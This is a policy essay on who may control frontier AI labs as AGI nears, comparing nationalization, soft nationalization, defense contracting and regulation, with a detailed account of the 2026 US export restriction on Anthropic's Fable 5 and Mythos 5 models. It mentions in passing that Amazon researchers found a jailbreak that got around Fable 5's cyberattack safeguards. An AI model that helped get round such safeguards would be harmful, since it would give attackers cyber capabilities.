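# Who Will Control Frontier AI Labs Near AGI: Rival Forecasts Short of Nationalization

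## What the rival forecasts disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The companies trying hardest to build it are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and all three are private-sector businesses. Forecasters disagree about whether the labs can stay in the private sector as AGI approaches. AGI could change countries' economies and the military balance between them, so a government might not want to leave it to private firms.

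Nationalization, the most drastic response open to a government, means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets and directs its work. Some forecasters expect this. Others expect the labs to become military contractors, join a consortium with government directors, continue as ordinary regulated businesses, or grow too powerful for any government to direct.

### The prediction of a government project

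In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 book-length essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his account, AI systems first show frightening capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington conclude that they need an equivalent of the Manhattan Project. The leading labs then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, follows by 2030. Aschenbrenner thought this could happen without literal nationalization, though he allowed that it might come to that. He expected something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed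 Martin, or a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, made a similar proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority level for defense orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of other work. The recommendation did not call for the state to own a lab. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

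The two texts define AGI differently. The commission defines it as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critical discussion of Aschenbrenner's timeline, Kannegieter (2024) defines it more loosely as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level. A model could meet Kannegieter's definition well before the commission's, so a forecast about who controls the labs "at AGI" may refer to quite different years depending on the definition.

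### Six rights that can sit in different hands

Knowing who owns a lab may not settle which forecast was right, as Aschenbrenner's Boeing comparison shows. Boeing has private shareholders. If OpenAI came to resemble it, Aschenbrenner could fairly say that his government project had arrived, and a forecaster who had predicted "defense contractor, not nationalization" could claim the same events as a win. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, makes a related objection to the word "nationalization". It argues that custody of frontier systems, control over access to them and authority over their release matter most, and that formal seizure is only the far end of a long range of controls. Dividing control into six rights makes the forecasts easier to compare.

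Ownership means legal title to a company's shares, which carry a claim on profits and usually votes for the board of directors. Even in a private company, it is a poor guide to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Yet Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. Together with employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to check ordinary shareholder control. On that reading, the public investors who bought shares in November 2026 acquired little more than a claim on future profits.

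Funding is the power to pay for chips, electricity and staff, or to stop paying. Customers and governments can fund a lab without owning any of it. Research direction is the choice of what to train next, how fast to go, and how to divide effort among commercial products, safety work and military projects. A large funder can influence those choices, but the two rights are separate when a customer buys a finished product without directing the research.

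Custody concerns who holds the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, since anyone with a copy can run it. Aschenbrenner stressed custody because he doubted that any private company could protect its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also noted that American firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess an assembled one. By that standard, even his own Project would leave an unusual amount in private hands, because companies would handle the finished system.

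Release authority is the power to decide whether a model is released, and to whom. In June 2026 the US government exercised much of this power over Anthropic, a company it did not own. The Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure it complied, according to a company prospectus described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The models became available again after the restrictions ended. The Cairo Review describes the episode as improvised, with the lab, intelligence agencies, White House officials and Amazon's cloud business all taking part, and concludes that nobody had settled who had the authority to decide.

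Terms of use govern what people with access to a model may do with it. In early 2026, the Pentagon already had Anthropic's model, but the two disagreed about whether Anthropic could forbid its use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

In their pure forms, the five end states distribute these rights differently. A defense prime contractor sells major systems directly to the military and manages the subcontractors. A consortium pools the work of several labs under a board that includes the government. Under arm's-length regulation, an agency enforces general, published rules on all labs but neither owns nor directs them. Under lab dominance, a company has either captured the officials meant to oversee it or become strong enough to ignore them.

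| End state | Ownership | Funding | Research direction | Custody of the weights | Release authority | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | The state | The state | The state | The state | The state | The state |
| Defense prime | Private shareholders | Military contracts alongside commercial sales | The company; the military sets requirements for what it orders | The company, with copies on classified government networks | The military for versions it orders, the company for the rest | Both sides, by negotiated contract |
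| Consortium | Member companies, possibly with the state | Members and the state jointly | A joint board with government directors | A shared secure site, possibly federal | The joint board, probably with a government veto | The state for military uses, the joint board for others |
| Arm's-length regulation | Private shareholders | Investors and customers | The company | The company, under published security rules | The company, unless a model fails a published legal test | The company, within general law |
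| Lab dominance | Founders or other private shareholders | The company's own revenue and investors | The company | The company | The company | The company, for government users too |

Ownership is a poor way to distinguish these outcomes. Private shareholders own the lab under defense contracting, regulation and lab dominance, though the three would differ greatly for citizens and the military. "The labs will stay private" is therefore a weak prediction. Authority over model releases and terms of use distinguishes the outcomes much better. A contractor negotiates both with one very large customer, a regulated firm follows rules that also bind its competitors, and a dominant lab makes its own decisions on both.

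Actual labs will not fit neatly into one row. A company could sell classified models to the military as a prime contractor while ordinary regulation covers its consumer products, and two labs in the same country could end up in different rows.

Government shareholding has no row of its own because it can accompany several of the others. A state might hold a minority stake in a defense contractor, contribute capital to a consortium, or own shares in a regulated lab only to give the public part of the profits. It could also own part of a dominant lab without having any influence over it. The US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. How much control a stake gives the government depends on the votes or vetoes attached to it.

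### How large the companies are

The price of taking ownership has risen very fast. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its founders sold another 23 million. Private placements of about $26 billion with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, which excludes the private placements, and compares it with the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

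The company was worth around $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Its shares closed their first day 17% higher, at $97.17. According to Reuters, as relayed by The Paypers, that price valued the company at $1.3 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares that employees and investors have a right to receive later.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300% from a year earlier. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure that Mowshowitz cites. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to an accounting rule that made the company revalue notes convertible into its stock as the stock rose in value, so the loss is a poor measure of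 how the business is doing. Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion by its own adjusted measure.

OpenAI's shares are not listed, so its figures come from press reports and are less firm. An early report, Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put its autumn funding round at $11 billion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, citing CNBC, later put it at $15 billion, half of what the company had first sought. Both give a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to CNBC figures cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A source quoted by Reuters said OpenAI has also told investors that its annualized revenue reached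 $50 billion and should hit $70 billion by the end of the year. Annualized revenue is a projection from recent sales, and OpenAI has not yet earned that much in any twelve-month period.

Buying both companies outright at these prices would cost about $3 trillion. Google DeepMind would be even harder to buy because it has no shares of its own, so a government would first have to carve it out of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A new owner would also take on the labs' obligations. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. These include at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business. Much of the hardware that runs Anthropic's models therefore belongs to other companies, and a state that seized the lab would not get that hardware with it.

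All this makes formal nationalization less likely, at least outside a crisis. The Cairo Review argues that legal problems over compensation, liability, antitrust and the constitution are a further reason to expect Washington to act indirectly. But a company's size protects its ownership far better than it protects the other five rights. The government paid no compensation for the export restrictions of June 2026, which took two of Anthropic's models away from all its customers.

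### Forecasts and proposals

Writers on this subject often move between predicting what will happen and arguing for what should. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, but the same chapter also argues at length that a government project is the only sane option. The two claims need different support. If the state would guard model weights better than a startup, that is a reason to want a government project, but it is a reason to expect one only if officials come to believe it and have the means to act. Aschenbrenner connects the two claims by saying he is sure that officials in Washington will see things as he does once superintelligence is clearly a matter of national security. Readers can accept or doubt that prediction whether or not they want a government project.

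The commission recommended what Congress should do but did not predict what it would do. The unanimous vote of an official advisory body is some evidence that the idea had respectable backing in Washington in 2024, but it is fairly weak evidence because Congress is free to ignore its advisers.

The Cairo Review mainly offers a forecast, which rivals Aschenbrenner's. It expects US labs to remain privately owned unless a sudden leap in capabilities changes the politics, but with security clearances, classified work, mandatory reporting and a government claim to priority in a crisis. In mid-2026 it judged that formal nationalization was not close, but that soft nationalization, in which government control grows without ownership, was already under way.

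It is hard to say how far this contradicts Aschenbrenner. He expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast has only just become testable. He also never specified how many of the six rights the government would have to hold before a "government project" existed. Very little had happened by the end of 2026 to support his forecast if he meant custody of the weights and command over research. But if a decisive say over release is enough, the government briefly had that over two models in June 2026.

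## Government control that grows without ownership

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis forecast what they called "soft nationalization", partly in reply to Aschenbrenner. They agreed with him that the government would want much more control over frontier AI, but thought it was unrealistic to expect a new Manhattan Project. In their model, officials use one policy measure after another as their national security concerns grow, and turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

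### The 2024 argument

Cheng and Katzke argued that private American companies lead the field and will probably be among the first to build AI that transforms the economy and warfare. They expected Washington to want more say over the labs as their systems become more useful for cyberattacks and weapons, because American governments have treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades. For the same reason, they expected the government to avoid holding back American AI research unless an international agreement also bound China.

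These premises would support Aschenbrenner's forecast just as well. The disagreement is about why the government would stop short of ownership, and Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons. Officials would expect a takeover to weaken the American lead by removing competition and the incentives that come with it. A takeover would also be very hard to carry out. Several leading labs are part of companies worth more than $1 trillion, which have built their long-term plans around AI and would fight in court and in Congress to keep it. Many takeover plans would also require the state to own the chipmaker Nvidia, then worth $3 trillion.

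Their remaining reason is that the government could probably get what it wants through measures far short of nationalization. This is the strongest of their reasons because it would still hold if the legal and financial obstacles disappeared.

Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of levers, each with mild and intrusive versions. The table's last column adds the decision right that each set would mainly affect.

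| Lever | A mild version | An intrusive version | Right mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data on usage and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab | None directly |
| Management | Advisory roles for officials | Government appointment of executives | Research direction |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | A merger of lab teams into a federal agency | Funding and research direction |
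| Development limits | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size | Research direction |
| Customer limits | Disclosure of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor | Release authority |
| Use limits | Reports on misuse | Bans on particular uses | Terms of use |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters | Research direction |
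| Personnel | Security clearances | State employment of key researchers | Research direction |
| Research secrecy | Classification of some findings | State ownership of intellectual property | Ownership and custody |
| Cybersecurity | Reports on security incidents | Compulsory outside audits | Custody |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch for running models | Release authority |
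| Shareholding | A minority stake | A full buyout | Ownership |
| Profits | Special taxes | Caps on investors' returns | Ownership |

The list is so broad that it covers almost anything Washington might do to a lab. One early reader objected that most American industries are substantially regulated, yet nobody calls them even softly nationalized. Cheng and Katzke conceded that the label fits the milder levers badly. The forecast would be easier to check under a stricter test, which would count soft nationalization as having occurred only when at least one of the six rights moves from a company to the state and stays there. Neither reporting rules alone nor an ordinary contract would meet that test.

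They also sketched three scenarios. In the first, set in early 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top researchers, and the US government limits where researchers may work and travel. In the second, China develops swarms of autonomous drones in late 2029, and the US government responds with security clearances, board seats and permits for computing power. In the third, set in 2035, a biotechnology startup discovers a modeling technique that makes bioweapons easy to design, and the US government buys the startup outright and bans private research on the technique.

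Cheng and Katzke offered the scenarios as illustrations and did not claim that any was likely. In them, the only company the state buys is a startup, which would cost a tiny fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic would. That scenario shows how a government might nationalize one dangerous technology and leave the large labs in private hands.

### Whether ownership would add anything

Another reader found the case against full nationalization unconvincing because it treated AI as a normal technology. Lawsuits and falling share prices would deter officials who see AI as one more industry, but would matter much less to those who believe in superintelligence and fear it. A government run by such officials would get around these obstacles and end up with nationalization or something practically identical. If officials underrate AGI until a crisis and then change their minds quickly, the years of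 gradual escalation might never happen.

Cheng and Katzke replied that the state could control the uses of AI it cares about, such as cyber operations and weapons development, and keep the technology from China while owning little or none of a lab. Given the legal and political drawbacks, they did not see much that ownership would add. They also expected officials to need perhaps three to five years to become as worried as AI safety researchers already were. In the meantime, the government would try many means of control short of ownership, and how well these worked would help decide whether it took ownership.

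The reply is convincing when the government wants to stop something. To keep a model away from foreign hackers, officials need an order that the lab must obey, and owning the lab's shares would not make that order much more effective. The reply is less convincing when the government wants a lab to do something difficult for years, such as moving its best researchers and most of its computing power to a secret military program. An owner can set the budget and replace managers who object, but cannot stop researchers from resigning. Ownership would therefore add most in the kind of project Aschenbrenner described and least in the disputes over releases that arose in 2026.

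### Three stages of escalation

The Cairo Review describes soft nationalization as a sequence of stages. In the first, visibility, labs report their test results, large computing clusters and security incidents, and government evaluators examine their models. The government gains early warning, but none of the six rights changes hands. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some of this reporting under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. By 2026, the labs were cooperating voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates models. Even this voluntary testing was politically delicate. The department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the evaluations, then took it down soon after.

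In the second stage, conditional permission, officials get access to frontier training runs and can hold back some deployments. They can also limit a risky model to trusted users, require monitoring tied to users' identities, and restrict the release of weights. The state then shares control over releases and has some influence over terms of use.

The third stage is operational integration. Labs develop classified models, come to depend on military and intelligence contracts, and allocate computing capacity as the government directs. Some models run only in secure facilities. The state now also has some control over research direction and custody of the models, although private shareholders still own the company. Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only if these arrangements disappoint the government or a crisis occurs.

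Four kinds of event could push Washington into the third stage or beyond. A model might cross a widely recognized danger threshold, for example by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier. Officials might learn of a major training run too late to evaluate it. The military might become so dependent on frontier models that it demands guaranteed access and the right to override the developer. China might make a breakthrough, or combine its models with military systems in a way that appears to threaten the American advantage. Some politicians have already raised the most extreme response. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this as contingency planning.

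The stages help sort kinds of control, but they have not occurred in order. In early June 2026, press reports suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Such use belongs to the third stage, but officials still had no settled procedure for the second, in which they would decide whether a commercial model could be released.

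### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May that would have created a procedure, but he canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. The White House had already invited top AI executives to attend, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called him to argue that a 90-day government review would slow American labs in their race with China.

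Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also gave the secretary of commerce a consulting role.

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and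 work with officials to choose trusted partners who will get it early.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those other partners, so the government would see a covered model before nearly everyone else outside the lab. But the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

The president decided to create the arrangement, and the NSA decides which models it applies to. A company can refuse to take part, and the section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or any other compulsory approval before release. But that sentence restricts only what officials can do under the section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so an agency with a suitable statute could still block a release.

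The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how many permanent procedures it creates, including the classified tests and a government-run review period. This reading is fair, because once the NSA has staff, benchmarks and a regular place in the release schedule, a later president or Congress could make the review compulsory without designing it from scratch. The order itself moved none of the six rights to the state, so on the stricter test it counts as preparation for soft nationalization.

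### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the signing, the government used a different power. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5, whose hacking skills the company considered too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 had added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. The US government therefore already had some of the early visibility that the new order was meant to provide.

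Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They reported that it gave users information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the matter escalated on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. The Miami Herald names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the officials Jassy told.

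Amazon has invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic and sells it computing power through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon had no legal authority over the release, but it could test the model, and its chief executive could reach senior officials directly. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) left open whether the White House had asked for the tests. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become something like regulators, because every large lab depends on a few of them, but this one episode is weak evidence for that.

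Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that someone from the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. But The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began with the written order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. Anthropic had shut Fable down by 10 p.m.

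The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models. It made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees, so some of the researchers who worked on the models lost access to them. Although the order did not require it, Anthropic cut off Americans too, presumably because it had no quick way to check the citizenship of its users, who by its count numbered in the hundreds of millions.

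#### The legal basis

The government did not publish the order or name the law behind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

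The later letter that ended the restrictions supports this explanation. It says the models no longer need a license for export or "deemed export", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A deemed export happens when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which is how an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

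Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since earlier letters concerned specific buyers and this one covered all foreigners everywhere. The order also may not fit the statute, because the publicly known concern was cyberattacks, and it is not obvious that a jailbreak of this kind has anything to do with developing weapons of mass destruction. Without the text of the order, nobody outside the government and the company can check what officials found or whether the law allowed them to act on it.

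#### Whether the danger justified the order

Anthropic says that the technique it reviewed amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's reaction wildly disproportionate. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, so neither its account nor her judgment is conclusive, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

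The government's motives may also have gone beyond the jailbreak. A source told Axios that officials disliked how Anthropic handled the launch and thought it wasn't serious enough. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February during their dispute over military use. If that is right, the episode is weaker evidence of a general trend toward control, because it might not have happened to a lab on better terms with the government.

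#### How the restriction ended

Anthropic complied under protest and began to negotiate. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, while Dario Amodei stayed in the background, according to Fortune (2026). The company had confidentially filed to go public weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion. It had a strong reason to settle, because a long dispute with the government over its best product would have been hard to explain to investors.

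In the last week of June, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

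In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is very broad. Anthropic could offer Mythos and Fable again, but the government kept the power to restrict them and gained a role in the company's future models.

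The formal decision was therefore Commerce's, apparently under export law, although White House officials had led the attempt to persuade Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse their request on Friday morning, but it treated the written order that evening as binding.

### The request to OpenAI

Days later, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners vetted by the government, and OpenAI agreed. The evidence for this is weaker than for the Fable 5 dispute, because Anthropic published its own account of that dispute and reporters saw the letter that ended it.

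If the report is right, the administration delayed general access to a leading model without issuing an order. The closest thing to a legal basis was the June executive order, which calls for a voluntary arrangement in which developers and officials choose early partners together. Agencies had until the beginning of August to design it. Formally, then, OpenAI made the decision and could have refused.

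OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model within a day after that competitor turned down a request. A government that has recently done this does not need to threaten every lab. But labs sometimes limit risky models on their own initiative, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, and OpenAI may have wanted a cautious launch anyway. Roko's Basilisk concludes that both labs' release calendars "now run through Washington", but two cases in one month, one of them thinly documented, do not show that the arrangement will last.

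The Cairo Review offers some further support for the idea that an informal system of review was forming. It cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. Such an expectation can shape behavior as much as a rule does, and it is harder to challenge because there is no text to interpret or formal decision to appeal.

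### How the forecast has fared

Cheng and Katzke were right that the government could exert extensive control without owning anything. The Fable order combined two of their levers, customer limits and export controls, and it worked within hours. Their forecast that a cautious government would avoid measures that held back American AI research looks less accurate. Officials took two of the country's most capable models out of use for more than two weeks, without any agreement with China and over the objections of the company that built them.

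The record also gives reason to doubt that government control will only grow. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, which had put export controls on AI, because it would have burdened companies and stifled innovation. A year later, industry objections helped cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. The restriction of Fable lasted 18 days. Large companies can evidently get controls loosened, especially when they persuade the president that the controls help China.

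The 2025 retreats removed much of what the previous administration had built, while those of 2026 left a classified testing process in place in one case and Anthropic's commitments on future models in the other. This is consistent with gradual escalation, but two examples from a single summer are too few to show that control now only increases. The episode fails the stricter test because the state's release authority over the two models did not last, though the government kept the ability to reclaim it.

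The next step is hard to predict because nobody had defined in advance how dangerous a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, what evidence the government must show, or where a company could appeal. Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security warns that Commerce may be left with only more private, one-off orders unless the administration is willing to consider wider safety rules. The Cairo Review likewise expects soft nationalization to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

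The government's improvised use of its power over American releases may limit how far it goes, because each use gives foreign customers a reason to choose models it cannot control. A hospital or bank in Europe that built its systems on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a letter it was not allowed to read. The Cairo Review argues that such episodes make open-weight models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, since a customer who has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever Washington decides.

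## Labs as defense prime contractors

A government that wants dependable access to frontier models could buy that access the way it buys fighter jets and submarines, instead of issuing sudden orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline. The Cairo Review, like Aschenbrenner, uses the defense industry as its model. It argues that this arrangement suits the American system better than outright state ownership.

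The usual precedent is the Second World War. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* recounts that Franklin Roosevelt's administration left Detroit's car factories in private hands, paid for new plants, guaranteed to buy their output, and let private firms run them. Unlike the frontier labs, those firms had one overwhelmingly important customer for as long as the war lasted.

### How prime contracting works

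A prime contractor's shareholders keep the profits, but the conditions of the work give the government a say in many of the company's decisions.

| Feature | What it means in practice | Right that shifts toward the government |
|---|---|---|
| A single dominant buyer | The Pentagon buys most of the output, and foreign sales of weapons need federal approval | Funding and release authority |
| Requirements set by the buyer | Officials specify what the system must do and test it before they accept it | Research direction |
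| Cost-plus contracts | The government repays audited costs and adds a fee | Funding and research direction |
| Fixed-price contracts | The company delivers for an agreed sum and absorbs any overrun | Funding, with less say over how the work proceeds |
| Security clearances | The government decides which people and buildings can handle classified material | Custody |
| Limits on foreign ownership | Foreign investors may have to give up votes or access to information | Ownership |
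| Government rights in data | The government can use, and sometimes share, designs that it paid for | Custody and terms of use |
| Priority-rated orders | The company must fill certain military orders before other work | Research direction, through a claim on capacity |

Cost-plus contracts suit projects whose cost nobody can predict, such as a new type of aircraft. Because the government repays the costs, its auditors inspect the company's books, and officials can change the work while it is under way. Federal law limits a fixed fee on a cost-plus research contract to 15% of the estimated cost. Fixed-price contracts leave the company freer, but it can lose a lot of money if it misjudges the cost. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on a tanker aircraft that it agreed to build for the Air Force at a fixed price.

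Neither type looks attractive to a frontier lab. Investors valued Anthropic at more than 20 times its annualized revenue at the November offer price because they expected enormous growth, and a business with capped fees could not deliver that growth.

Data rights depend mainly on who paid for development. If the government pays for all of it, it can normally use and change the software and give it to anyone, including a competitor. If a company pays for all of it and sells the software commercially, the government usually gets the same license as other customers, unless that license conflicts with federal law or does not meet the government's needs. Private investors and customers have paid for nearly all frontier models, so a lab's usage policy applies to the military unless the military negotiates it away.

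Priority ratings under the Defense Production Act would matter most when computing power is scarce, because a lab might then have to serve military users before commercial ones. The regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. If that argument succeeded, a rating would get the military faster service but would not allow uses that the policy prohibits.

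Foreign ownership rules could also be a problem for the labs. To handle classified material, a company must show that foreign investors cannot control it or gain access to the material. In serious cases, cleared American citizens must vote the foreign owner's shares. The labs have raised money from Gulf sovereign funds, among others, though small passive stakes rarely cause much trouble.

### What the labs have sold to the military

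In mid-2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's was meant to run for two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the company's two lawsuits against the Pentagon.

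The $200 million was a ceiling, and the initial commitments could be a small fraction of that. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million at the outset. It described the deal as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. Agencies use these agreements to attract companies that would not accept a normal defense contract, and the two sides negotiate terms such as data rights. The awards therefore gave the labs a direct relationship with the Pentagon but few of a prime contractor's obligations.

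Much of the military's use of Claude came through other companies, with Anthropic as a supplier to a prime contractor. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role was to supply the model, either to the department or to a prime contractor that built it into a larger product.

Anthropic was more deeply involved in defense work than its competitors. It obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

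That lead did not last. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company had reached its own agreement to put its models on the department's classified network. The deal gave the Pentagon another supplier for its most sensitive work. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

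### Why the buyer has little financial leverage

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million of its agreement with Anthropic in a single year, that would have been about 0.3% of this revenue. Spread evenly over the agreement's planned two years, it would have been about 0.15% a year, and actual spending may have been lower.

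Lockheed Martin's annual report for 2024 attributes 73% of its $71 billion in sales to the US government. On these figures, Lockheed's dependence on Washington is more than 200 times Anthropic's. A company in Lockheed's position can argue with its main customer about price and schedule, but it would lose most of its sales if it lost that customer over a matter of principle. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's direct business with little effect on its revenue.

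The Pentagon's financial leverage over Anthropic shrank quickly. When Anthropic signed the agreement in July 2025, press reports put its annualized revenue at about $4 billion, so $200 million was about 5% of it. Even then, the Pentagon had very little financial leverage over Anthropic compared with what it had over Lockheed.

#### Dependence through other companies

Anthropic could lose more from government restrictions than the value of its direct contract. In its California lawsuit, the company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for non-defense work it was doing for the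 Food and Drug Administration.

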